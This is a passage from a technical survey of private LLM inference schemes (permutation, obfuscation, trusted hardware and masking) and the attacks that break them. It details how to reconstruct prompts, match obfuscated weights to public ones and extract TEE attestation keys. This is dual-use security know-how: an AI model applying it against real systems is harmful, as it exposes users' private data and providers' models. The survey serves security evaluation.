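Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, applied permutations to whole language models. They had developed a security chatbot for a university campus and an assistant for car cabins, and for each they had to rent machines to serve a model they had trained. Their scheme, STIP, therefore involves a developer who owns the weights, a host who runs them, and users who own the prompts, and it requires that the developer and the host do not collude.

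The developer draws one permutation for the vectors that pass between layers, another for the output scores, and three more for the inside of each layer. It reorders the weights to match, sends them to the host, and gives users only the permutations for the input and the output. A user looks up the prompt's embeddings, reorders their coordinates, and sends them to the host. The host runs the model with its usual software and returns the scores in shuffled order. The user restores the order, picks the next token, and sends that token's shuffled embedding for the next round. STIP generated 100 tokens in three seconds over a wired connection, and Yuan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they tested it on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

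The host sees shuffled embeddings and shuffled weights. Yuan and colleagues chose to shuffle coordinates instead of tokens partly because a prompt of five tokens has only 120 orderings. A vector of d coordinates has d! orderings, so a host has a 1/d! chance of guessing the right one, and d is 4,096 even in a fairly small Llama model. They also measured the distance correlation between original and shuffled embeddings, a statistic that is zero when two sets of numbers are independent. It fell from 0.14 for vectors of 128 coordinates to 0.017 for vectors of 8,192. Random linear projection, their comparison method, averaged more than 0.6.

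Yuan and colleagues identify two ways for the host to find the users' permutation. If it learns one prompt's embeddings, it can match their columns with those of the shuffled version. It can also pose as a user and get the permutation from the developer. They suggest changing the permutations regularly and running several copies of the model, each shuffled differently. Regular changes matter for other shuffling schemes too. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that if a scheme called KV-Cloak reuses its secret, an attacker can recover all the tokens in each block of a KV cache, though not necessarily their order.

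STIP also depends on secret weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) states that STIP's security collapses for open-source models, where a host can compare the shuffled weights with the published ones. A hospital that uses an unmodified open-weight model would therefore get little protection from STIP.

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses permutations only for the nonlinear steps. The scheme has a model provider, a user, and a helper who prepares random numbers beforehand. The provider and the user compute matrix products on secret shares, using Beaver triples. Since the weights never change, the provider masks them once, and both parties reuse the masked copy for every prompt.

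For a nonlinear step, the provider chooses a permutation, and the two parties combine their shares so that the user receives the values in shuffled order. The user applies the function, and a second exchange turns the result back into shares in the original order. At the end, the user receives shuffled scores for the whole vocabulary and picks one. The user then learns which token it was through a lookup under homomorphic encryption, which hides the choice from the provider.

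In PermLLM, the user, not the provider, sees the shuffled values. The permutations mainly protect the provider's weights, while the secrecy of the prompt depends on the secret sharing. In the fast version, the secret sharing is also heuristic. GPUs handle decimals better than whole numbers modulo q, so Zheng and colleagues hide each decimal under random noise about 100 times larger, which is weaker than a one-time pad. A slower version with whole numbers would avoid this weakness.

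Their argument for the permutations again rests on the number of possible orderings. With 32 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step), the scores have more than 2¹¹⁷ orderings, and a vector of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰. In return, one layer of a model with vectors of that size takes 0.12 seconds and 20 rounds of messages on a fast connection, compared with 11.45 seconds and about 1,500 rounds for PUMA. The 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM generates a token about every three seconds when the parties are in cities roughly 400 kilometres apart.

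*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a leak in STIP. When the host multiplies shuffled queries by shuffled keys, the permutation cancels, as the swap did in the example with q and k, and the host obtains the original attention scores. The researchers ran an attack that adjusts a dummy prompt until its scores match the observed ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the true text, the reconstructed prompts scored 100 for BERT-large and 96.7 for GPT-2-large.

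Centaur combines STIP's shuffled weights with secret sharing. The developer shuffles the weights and gives them to the host. The client splits its input into one share for the developer and one for the host. Both multiply their shares by the shuffled weights without exchanging messages. Comparing queries with keys requires a slower secure multiplication because both are private. For each nonlinear step, the developer sends its share to the host, which then sees all the values in shuffled order. The host applies the function and splits the result into new shares.

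Centaur shuffles the attention scores too, and the attack's score on them dropped below 1.4 for both models. Random inputs scored 0.3 or less. Centaur ran 5 to 30 times faster than three systems built on secure multi-party computation, but it does not yet support a KV cache, and the developer has to take part in every computation.

Like the other two teams, Luo, Chen and colleagues count the possible permutations, about 2¹¹³⁷² for a vector of 1,280 numbers, but they rely mainly on their attack tests. They acknowledge that a permutation-based scheme "cannot directly achieve theoretical security" and argue that provable methods have too much overhead for large models. Thomas and colleagues have since recovered prompts almost perfectly from hidden states shuffled in the ways that all three schemes use. In PermLLM as published, however, only the user sees those states.

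### Covariant obfuscation

AloePri shuffles the vocabulary so that each token has a secret substitute. "Patient has fever" might become "lemon train seven", which the client sends to the host as an ordinary prompt. The general method is called covariant obfuscation because the data and the weights change together. It is defined for a model f that takes an input x and weights θ and produces an output y. The definition has five parts, which the earlier swap example illustrates.

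| Part | Purpose | In the swap example |
|---|---|---|
| φ_X | Disguises the input | Swap the coordinates of x |
| φ_Θ | Transforms the weights | Swap the rows and columns of W |
| φ_Y | Gives the disguised form of the output | Swap the output's coordinates |
| ψ_Y | Removes the disguise from the output | Swap them back |
| f̃ | Computes on disguised data | Multiply, then apply ReLU |

The parts must satisfy two conditions. First, ψ_Y must exactly undo φ_Y. Second, computing on disguised data must give nearly the same result as computing normally and then disguising the output. In symbols, the expected distance between

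f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)) and φ_Y(f(x, θ))

must be at most a constant e, the obfuscation error. It is zero in the swap example. AloePri accepts a small positive error so that it can add noise to the weights.

This definition includes methods that disguise the data but not the weights. These methods must rely on the original model to handle altered input, and the ones the AloePri paper tested lost much more accuracy.

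Three theorems let a designer disguise each component separately and then join them. If one component follows another, the output disguise of the first must be the input disguise of the second. The combined error is at most M·e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the first and second components and M limits how much the second can magnify a difference in its input. With M = 3, e₁ = 0.01 and e₂ = 0.02, the total is at most 0.05. If components run side by side, or the model adds their outputs, their errors add. The factors M multiply across layers, so the guaranteed limit can become very loose over dozens of layers, and only testing can show how accurate a disguised model is.

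### Hiding the permutation in the weights

If "lemon" stands for "patient", the host's embedding table must hold the vector for "patient" in the row for "lemon". The client therefore shuffles the table's rows and applies the same shuffle to the columns of the final matrix, which produces the scores. The host's model then takes input and produces output entirely in the substitute vocabulary, so it can feed each new token back into itself without contacting the client, which STIP cannot do. But shuffling alone would be useless with an open-weight model, because the host could match each shuffled row to its original in the published table.

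The client first adds noise to both matrices. At the recommended setting, the noise in the embedding table has the same standard deviation as the table's numbers, and the noise in the final matrix has a fifth of that matrix's standard deviation. This does little harm to the model's performance, probably because each token has thousands of coordinates and independent errors largely cancel when the model adds them up.

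The client then multiplies the table by a random key matrix P. It puts an inverse key matrix Q, for which PQ is the identity, at the start of later weight matrices, and a key matrix at the end of those that write back to the hidden state. These matrices work like P and Q in the two-coordinate example, except that they also make the vectors longer. At the default setting, a vector of 4,096 numbers becomes one of 4,352. Because of the extra dimensions, infinitely many matrices Q undo the same P, so the client can use a different one for each weight matrix.

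Some parts of the model need other treatment:

- In the feed-forward part, the client shuffles the values that go through SiLU, since a general matrix would give wrong results there.
- In attention, modern models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. The client rotates and rescales these pairs in ways that cancel when the host compares a query with a key. It also shuffles nearby pairs, which slightly changes the result, and shuffles whole attention heads.
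- A key matrix changes the length of a vector, which affects normalisation. The client includes a constant that corrects the length on average.

AloePri's designers showed why it needs several of these layers by running the attack of Dong and colleagues, which reconstructs a prompt from internal values. With noise alone, the attack recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden states and 87% from the attention scores. Key matrices cut recovery from hidden states to 0.8%, but recovery from attention scores stayed at 87% because the matrices cancel when the host computes those scores. Shuffling the heads and pairs reduced both figures to zero.

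Key matrices also fail to protect the weights if the host multiplies two weight matrices together. When it multiplies the disguised embedding table by the next weight matrix, P and Q cancel. The result is the same product the host can compute from the public model, except for noise and shuffled rows and columns. The host can sort the numbers within each row, which removes the effect of the column shuffle, and then look for the most similar row in the public version. Noise is the main obstacle to this vocabulary-matching attack. When the designers halved the noise in the embedding table of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack recovered more than 30% of tokens.

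### The client's work

The client prepares the model once, before it sends any prompts. It downloads the weights, draws the permutation, noise and key matrices, transforms every weight matrix and uploads the result. On a machine with 96 processor cores and no GPU, this took three to ten minutes for models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and about eight hours for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. After that, the client only has to replace tokens in the prompt and translate the response back, using a table with one entry per token.

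This procedure requires access to the original weights. For closed models, the designers suggest a workaround they have not built, in which the provider would encrypt the weights homomorphically, let the client disguise the encrypted weights, and then decrypt the result.

A host with many customers also needs a separate copy of the model for each client's permutation. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of DeepSeek's weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes. A bank that rents a whole cluster can easily accept this, but a small clinic that now shares one copy with thousands of other customers would lose most of the savings from sharing.

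### Results on DeepSeek

The table compares the original DeepSeek model with its disguised version on five standard tests, as reported in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*.

| Test | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.72 | 90.67 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 87.67 | 85.65 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.51 | 95.12 |
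| PIQA (physical common sense) | 83.84 | 80.96 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.69 | 84.66 |

The designers summarise this as a loss of 0 to 3.5% relative to the original score. The largest drop is 2.9 points, on PIQA. On MMLU, the test they used to define a noticeable loss, DeepSeek lost only about one point. Two smaller models, the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, lost 3.1 and 3.4 points on MMLU. Both losses exceed the designers' yardstick, the 2.6-point gap between the two generations of Claude, so users of those models might notice the difference.

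The speed results are more consistent. For a single request, the disguised DeepSeek model produced its first token after 172 milliseconds, compared with 166 for the original, and each further token took 19.6 milliseconds instead of 19.1. With four requests at once, the disguise delayed the first token by 15 milliseconds. These differences are all well below 100 milliseconds, the shortest delay people can perceive.

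On DeepSeek, the vocabulary-matching attack recovered 4.8% of the tokens in a set of prompts containing personal information, and 1.1% of the personal details. The paper bases its claim that attackers recover less than 5% of tokens on this attack, the only one for which it gives a DeepSeek result. The team tested a wider range of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three recovered nothing, one recovered 6% of tokens, and vocabulary matching recovered 13.5%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, vocabulary matching recovered 25% of tokens but only 1.6% of the personal details. A hospital should therefore ask for results on the exact model it plans to use.

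All these figures assume an honest-but-curious host that knows how AloePri works, has the public model, and sees every disguised prompt and response. The host may analyse the weights, train its own models to reverse the disguise, or count tokens. Because a token always has the same substitute, an attacker would win the game that defines provable security. The attacker could submit "no no" and "no fever", then tell which one the client had used by checking whether the two disguised tokens matched. The designers offer formal bounds on leakage, but they rely on experiments to show how well AloePri resists practical attacks.

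### Equivariant encryption

Nesa, a company that works on running models across networks of untrusted machines, has proposed a similar method under the name equivariant encryption. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, define it by the condition

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p),

where p is the plaintext and F is any linear operation or one of a set of nonlinear ones. As in AloePri, someone transforms the model once in advance, and the machines then work with scrambled token IDs. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ran 9% slower than the original in one test and about as fast in another, which used vLLM and batches of 256 inputs.

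Buban and colleagues base the scheme's security on a "large combinatorial space", although its name suggests a cryptographic guarantee. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an attacker would have 128,000! possible substitutions to search. They argue that this would take too much computation, whether the attacker samples substitutions at random or starts from a guess and keeps each swap of two tokens that makes the decoded text more plausible. However, their published benchmarks measure only speed and how closely the outputs match. Their analysis also considers an attacker who collects scrambled prompts and responses, but not a host that compares the transformed weights with the public ones. That comparison was the attack that recovered the most tokens from AloePri.

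## The case for trusted hardware, alone or with obfuscated offloading

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the host's machine computes on ordinary numbers, but the processor stops the host from reading them. Supporters think this makes both heavy cryptography and obfuscation unnecessary. The model runs unmodified and gives the same answers, and the client can check what software is running before it sends anything. But the client must trust the chip's manufacturer and accept that the protection may fail against someone who opens the machine.

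### How the processor keeps the host out

Normally, a machine's operating system can read the memory of every program it runs, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers. A TEE blocks both from reading the memory it protects. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, in which a hospital can install its usual software. The processor also encrypts everything this confidential virtual machine writes to the memory modules, using a key that stays on the chip.

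The hospital still has to know that a distant machine really works this way. Attestation gives it evidence:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
3. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. If both match, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine and sends the note.

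A confidential GPU extends the boundary to a second chip. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, and the two then encrypt the data they exchange. The model runs on unencrypted data inside the GPU. *SpliTEE* cautions that Nvidia, which released the first such GPU, has published few specifications, and that according to some sources the GPU does not encrypt its memory. That memory is in the same package as the processor, so it is much harder to tap than memory modules in slots.

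### Speed and availability

In SpliTEE's tests on a single machine, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 took 13 times as long to run on the CPU without TDX as on the GPU, and 14 times as long inside TDX. TDX therefore added less than a tenth to the CPU running time. Nearly all of the slowdown came from not using the GPU, which TDX did not protect on that machine.

A confidential GPU removes most of that delay. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* describes encrypted transfers between the processor and GPU as a significant overhead, but when the whole model fits in the GPU's memory, little more than the prompt and the response has to move between them. Splitting a large model across several GPUs requires far more traffic.

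Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all rent out confidential virtual machines with GPUs, according to *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) finds that mature support is largely confined to recent Nvidia server chips. *Confidential and Efficient Implementation of Lightweight Large Language Models* (Feng, Dong and Wang) also reports that most TEEs cannot meet the memory and computing demands of language models.

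Trusted hardware also makes it harder for clients to share a model. When Huang and colleagues gave each client a confidential virtual machine with its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, each copy took up 16.24 gigabytes, and waiting times rose sharply as clients were added. A provider could instead serve all clients from one attested machine, but they would then depend on that machine's software to keep their prompts separate.

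### Reading secrets off the memory bus

Someone with access to a machine can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, and use it to watch or redirect the traffic. In 2025 researchers published three attacks of this kind, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. Memory encryption in current TEEs depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Such encryption does not meet the security definition that lets an attacker request several encryptions under one key. Suppose a program that signs messages either changes a stored value or leaves it alone, depending on one bit of its secret key. A host watching the memory bus can see whether the ciphertext changed and learn the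 bit without decrypting anything.

TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current generation of memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack extracts the complete provisioning certification key from Intel TDX, which is used to certify a machine's attestations. This is worse than the loss of one note, because a host with that key can run the hospital's software with no protection and still produce an attestation that passes every check. On AMD machines, TEE.fail bypasses a feature that hides ciphertexts from the host's software by reading them from the wires instead. WireTap uses the same kind of access against the server version of SGX.

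Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so the host can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Processors check for such duplicates at startup, but the interposer can create them after the check.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer and uses only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which lets the attacker run code on the chip's security processor and then read the seed through a badly protected controller. Since the chip derives its attestation keys from this seed, the host can sign an attestation for up-to-date firmware while running something else.

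Intel and AMD don't promise that these products will stop attacks through the memory bus. AMD has introduced mitigations for some memory attacks. A full fix would require new encryption circuits in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for them as unrealistic as of 2026. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

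### When the host owns the machine

These attacks matter most when the untrusted party has physical access to the hardware, as the host does in outsourced inference. A TEE protects the hospital well against an employee who browses logs, a customer who breaks into the hypervisor, or a court order that covers only stored files. It protects much less against a host willing to physically open one of its own servers.

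The likelihood of such an attack depends on the host. In a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get an interposer past guards and colleagues and into the right machine. On a marketplace where anyone can rent out a GPU, the host may keep the machine at home, in which case a valid attestation gives little assurance.

Some proposals try to compensate by adding evidence about the machine's surroundings. *TEE Anchor* would have the organisation that runs a machine endorse it, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure clients that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. Both can rule out a machine kept on a stranger's premises, but they don't help a client who distrusts the data centre's owner, because both rely on that owner's reputation.

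### A small TEE and a large ordinary GPU

An operator may own a few GPUs that support confidential computing and many older ones that don't. GELO is designed for such a cluster, with some Nvidia H200s, which have this support, and a larger pool of L40S cards, which lack it. It keeps the secrets in the TEE and sends only disguised matrix products to the other GPUs. Tramèr and Boneh introduced this division in 2019 with Slalom, which hides each input with a one-time pad. More recent systems replace the pad with disguises that suit language models better, but less can be proved about their security.

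These hybrids all rely on the TEE as much as a TEE-only design does. GELO and Talaria (Huang and colleagues) exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and SpliTEE assumes that nobody can observe the TEE. If the host can read the masks off the memory bus, it can remove them from the offloaded data.

**GELO** mixes the hidden states of different tokens. The TEE collects the hidden states of n tokens as the rows of a matrix H, draws a random invertible n × n matrix A, and sends AH to the untrusted GPU. The GPU multiplies by the public weights W and returns AHW. The TEE then multiplies on the left by A⁻¹ to recover HW.

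Suppose two tokens have hidden states (2, 1) and (0, 3), and W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The correct results are (2, 4) and (0, 6). The TEE picks a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), so it sends the GPU the first state plus twice the second, (2, 7), and the sum of the two, (2, 4). The GPU returns (2, 16) and (2, 10). The TEE recovers the first token's result, (2, 4), by doubling the second output and subtracting the first, and the second token's result, (0, 6), by subtracting the second output from the first.

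Unlike STIP and AloePri, GELO leaves the weights alone, so it can draw a new A for every batch.

The host's task resembles separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones, which engineers call blind source separation. This can succeed when the sources have recognisable statistics, as hidden states do. The GELO paper reports that, among 3.5 million distinct vectors from the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B, nearly all had about the same length and most of their variation lay in roughly 123 of 4,096 dimensions.

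A fast choice of A makes matters worse. If A is orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is its inverse, then

UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH,

and the host learns exactly how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together. A general A avoids this leak, but inverting it takes longer and can magnify rounding errors. GELO's other remedy is to add random "shield" rows to the batch, about 5% of the total and up to ten times as long as the real ones.

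In the tests, protection depended heavily on these shield rows. With weak shields and larger batches, standard separation methods recovered some vectors almost exactly. The 5% of vectors they recovered best had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Names and diagnoses may well fit into 5% of a patient note. With shields ten times as long as the real rows, the similarity for the best 5% stayed below 0.28. The designers also gave the attacker some of the true hidden states, but this did not help it recover the others until it knew nearly the whole batch.

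They state that this evidence is not a cryptographic proof. They argue that the host gains nothing by collecting many batches, since each batch has its own A, and an attack on ten batches together did no better than an attack on one. But this argument assumes that the hidden states in different batches are independent. Successive layers process the same prompt, so their states are closely related.

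GELO took 20 to 30% longer than unprotected offloading for most batch sizes, and 50% longer for the largest, 8,192 tokens. These tests passed random data between two GPUs in one machine rather than running a working language model, and copying took about four-fifths of the time. GELO offloads only the matrix products in attention. The feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds of the weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B, stays in the TEE.

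**Talaria** has to protect the provider's weights as well as the user's data. A confidential virtual machine stores the KV cache and handles everything that doesn't need the weights, such as the softmax, normalisation and choosing the next token. The provider's ordinary GPU does the multiplications by the weight matrices W. The virtual machine hides each hidden state E with a mask M. To remove the mask from the result, it needs MW, which it can't compute itself because it is not supposed to know W.

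Huang and colleagues solve this by building every mask from a fixed public matrix B with m rows, where m is smaller than the length d of a hidden state. During setup, the provider computes BW once and hands it over. For each token, the virtual machine then draws a fresh secret matrix S, uses M = SB as the mask, and recovers the result as

(E + SB)W − S(BW) = EW.

Because B has fewer rows than W, many different weight matrices give the same BW, and the client's side cannot tell which is the real one.

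Without protection, an attack called TokenInfer recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens across four datasets, one of them made up of patient notes. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens and 1.25% of response tokens. Two other attacks did no better against Talaria. Talaria performed impressively against the attacks tried, and it left the model's output unchanged.

However, the masks cannot hide everything. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and B has the single row (1, 2), so every mask is a secret number times (1, 2). If the hidden state is (5, 3) and the secret number is 10, the host sees (15, 23). The host can double the first coordinate and subtract the second to get 7, which is also what the unmasked state gives (2·5 − 3 = 7), because the mask cancels whatever the secret number is.

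At Talaria's default setting, m is half of d, so half of the dimensions stay uncovered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and describe it as a deliberate compromise between hiding the prompt and hiding the weights. When they ran TokenInfer on the uncovered part alone, it recovered only 1.24% of tokens on one dataset and 0.47% on another.

TokenInfer is a trained classifier, but the provider has a more direct option. The first layer's input depends only on the token and the provider's own embedding table, so the provider could compute the uncovered part for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match, as in the KV cache attack described earlier. The mask does not prevent this, so when m is smaller than d, Talaria does not meet its stated goal that the host cannot distinguish two prompts of equal length.

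A hospital that uses an open-weight model has no weights to hide, so it does not need the compromise. It could let the masks cover every dimension, but it would lose the saving in computation. Unless the virtual machine prepares the product S(BW) beforehand, computing it takes m/d as many multiplications as the original job, which is half as many at the default setting and just as many when m equals d.

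In SpliTEE, the TEE stores random mask vectors η and the products Wη in advance, uses each pair once, and subtracts Wη from the GPU's result. Slalom does the same, but its masks require whole numbers, so it has to round the model's weights and inputs. When SpliTEE adapted Slalom to Llama with 8-bit numbers, none of the 100 test responses exactly matched the original model's.

SpliTEE keeps values as decimals and draws the noise η from a normal distribution with standard deviation Δ/ε, where Δ is an upper limit on how far apart two possible inputs can be. The privacy parameter ε means that telling two inputs apart must be at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. For ε = 1, the best possible attacker guesses right at most 69% of the time.

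Smaller values of ε give more privacy but make the answer less accurate through rounding error. For example, a computer that keeps seven significant digits stores 1.234567 + 1,000,000 as 1,000,001, and subtracting the million leaves 1. At ε = 1, 84 of 100 responses were identical to the original model's, and at ε = 10 all of them were.

On average, the split run took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU, while running everything in TDX took 14 times as long. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, generating 800 tokens took up to 36 seconds instead of almost 83. The split run therefore saves considerable time for an operator whose GPUs cannot be trusted, but it is still much slower than an unprotected GPU.

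The formal guarantee covers a single masked vector, but the model sends many. Repeating a guarantee k times multiplies ε by √k. Each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B sends at least three masked inputs per token, so one pass sends at least 84, enough to raise ε from 1 to about 9.2. At that value, the guarantee would allow an attacker to guess correctly more than 99.99% of the time. SpliTEE says it does not cover this total because doing so would require overwhelming noise, and it cites its attack tests instead.

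In those tests, a language model trained to reconstruct prompts produced text with 82% semantic similarity to the original when given unmasked values from several steps of the first layer. At ε = 1, the similarity was 5%, and the reconstruction shared fewer words with the prompt than two unrelated prompts share with each other. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000, but at ε = 2,500 the similarity reached 78%.

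This could equally mean that the attack is weak, though the designers take it as a sign that ε = 1 leaves a wide margin. At ε = 1,000 the noise has a standard deviation of Δ/1,000, so two tokens whose vectors are only Δ/100 apart differ by ten standard deviations. A host that compared each masked vector with the known vectors of all tokens should therefore be able to identify most of the tokens. An attack that fails at ε = 1,000 cannot show how safe ε = 1 is.

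### Using the same design to hide weights

The roles can also be reversed. A company may want to run its model on a customer's device without letting the customer copy it, or a hospital may want to prevent the host from seeing a model trained on the hospital's records. In both cases a TEE holds the secrets, and an untrusted GPU multiplies by disguised weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists such schemes, most of which combine reordering, rescaling and masks "heuristically".

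These models usually start from a public one, and the extra training changes each column of the weight matrix only slightly. Reordering the columns, or multiplying each by a positive number, does not change their directions. *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025) used this to break five schemes. Its attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each disguised column with the public column that points the same way.

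The same paper proposed **ArrowCloak** as a remedy. ArrowCloak computes one secret vector v, a random combination of all the columns, and replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret random numbers. It then shuffles the columns. For an input x, the GPU's result for this column is pᵢ(x·wᵢ) + qᵢ(x·v). The TEE computes x·v once, subtracts the right multiple of it from every result and divides by pᵢ. For BERT, this takes only 0.2% of the arithmetic of the full matrix products, and it reduced ArrowMatch to almost nothing.

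Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026 with an attack they call ArrowRevelio. ArrowCloak multiplies each column by a number p and adds q times a vector v, and they noticed that v is the same for every column. Suppose v is (0, 0, 10) and two of the columns are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 1). With p = 2 and q = 3, the first becomes (8, 2, 34). With p = 1 and q = 5, the second becomes (1, 3, 51). Both now point mostly along the third axis, which hides their original directions but reveals the direction of v. If the attacker ignores the third coordinate, the first column is (8, 2), exactly twice the original (4, 1), and the second is still (1, 3).

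In a real matrix, the attacker proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds the direction in which the disguised columns vary most, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. This is the direction of v.
2. It removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. It pairs them up so that the total similarity is as large as possible, which reveals the shuffle.
4. It estimates pᵢ and the amount of v in each column, and undoes both.

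The attacker needs the public weights and the disguised ones, but doesn't need to access the TEE or query the model. ArrowRevelio recovered 99.92 to 100% of the column positions in six tests with text and image models. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs. The whole attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT.

In addition to citing failed attacks, ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving learning with errors, a standard hard problem about noisy linear equations. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten their own equation to look like learning with errors, but had not shown that breaking ArrowCloak would solve that problem. Their conversion to whole numbers also introduced a wrong scaling factor, and the quantities they treated as independent all depend on the same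 weights. The designers had checked that the supposed noise follows a bell curve, but passing this check gave no protection. BERT passed it in all 73 of its protected layers, and ArrowRevelio still recovered every column position.

Adding several secret vectors instead of one makes the attack less useful, as the table of results from Liu and colleagues' tests on BERT shows. The last column gives the TEE's arithmetic as a share of the arithmetic it would need to compute all the protected products itself.

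| Secret vectors | Positions recovered | Agreement with the original | TEE's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. ArrowCloak reaches that level of protection only when the TEE does as much work as it would without the GPU.

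Wang, Guan and colleagues designed *SLIM* (ICML 2026) to improve both speed and security. In most schemes of this kind, the data returns to the TEE after each disguised product, which takes time. SLIM lets disguised values pass through several layers in a row. To hide the weights, it mixes the columns with one another instead of adding a shared vector to each. It does this with Householder matrices, which act as reflections, arranged in blocks so that each affects only a small group of columns, and combines them with repeated random shuffles. Wang and colleagues report that SLIM runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes and describe its security as robust. Mixing columns removes the pattern that ArrowMatch relied on, and there is no single added vector for ArrowRevelio to find. The blocks may still leave some other pattern, which an attacker could look for by comparing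 the whole disguised matrix with the public one, as Liu and colleagues do.

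## The case for light masks with a proof

GELO and Talaria are fast because they send plain matrix products to ordinary GPUs, but nobody has proved that their disguises hide the data. Several protocols from 2025 and 2026 also have the host multiply by the published weights, but they hide the data with masks that have a security proof. The client, or a trusted processor acting for it, does the rest of the work. If these protocols work as well as their designers report, users of open-weight models will soon be able to get provable security at a usable speed.

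### Hiding one product

Suppose the client wants the product Mx, where M has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x is (5, 1). All arithmetic is modulo 7. The client draws a random mask, (3, 6), adds it to x and sends the host the sum, (8, 7), which is (1, 0) modulo 7. The host multiplies this by M and returns (1, 3). The mask's product with M is (15, 33), or (1, 5). The client subtracts this from the host's result and gets (0, −2), or (0, 5). Multiplying x by M directly gives (7, 19), which is also (0, 5).

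If the client draws every number in the mask uniformly and never reuses the mask, the masking is a one-time pad, and the host does no more work than it would without protection.

The subtraction is the obstacle because finding (1, 5) takes as much work as the job itself. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is nearly 17 million multiplications.

Slalom's trusted processor does this computation before any input arrives. But each mask works only once, and Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the processor must still compute one full product for each input. Computing in advance may suit a processor that is idle at night, but it doesn't help one that is always busy.

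### Masks that are cheap to remove

A better mask would give its maker a shortcut for multiplying it by M but still look random to the host. *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) builds such masks from the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem.

Let L be a public random matrix with n rows and fewer columns, and let r be a short secret vector. Anyone who sees Lr can recover r by solving linear equations. The LPN assumption is that if we add a sparse secret vector s, which is zero in most entries and random in the others, nobody can efficiently tell Lr + s from a list of random numbers. Learning with errors, the related problem behind CKKS, instead adds a small error to every entry.

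The client uses Lr + s as its mask. The mask's product with M is

M(Lr + s) = (ML)r + Ms.

The client or the host computes ML once, and the client reuses it for every mask. For each mask, the client only has to multiply ML by the short vector r and add up the few columns of M where s is not zero. Secrecy requires the sparse part s, because without it every mask would be a combination of the columns of L, and the host could cancel the masks as it can cancel part of Talaria's. A successor to Slalom leaked information about its inputs in the same way.

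Braverman and Newman note that when M is public, an equivalent form of the assumption gives a simpler and faster scheme. Maverick, built by Merbaum and colleagues at Yale, uses this form. The mask is Ge, where e is a sparse secret vector and G is a public matrix from an error-correcting code, with many more columns than rows. The product P = MG is also public, and the client removes the mask by computing Pe.

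In the example above, let G have the columns (1, 4), (2, 1), (5, 3) and (2, 6). Multiplying each by M gives the columns of P, which are (2, 5), (4, 3), (4, 6) and (0, 2). The client picks e = (0, 2, 0, 3), so the mask is

2·(2, 1) + 3·(2, 6) = (10, 20), or (3, 6),

the same mask as before. To remove it, the client combines the same two columns of P:

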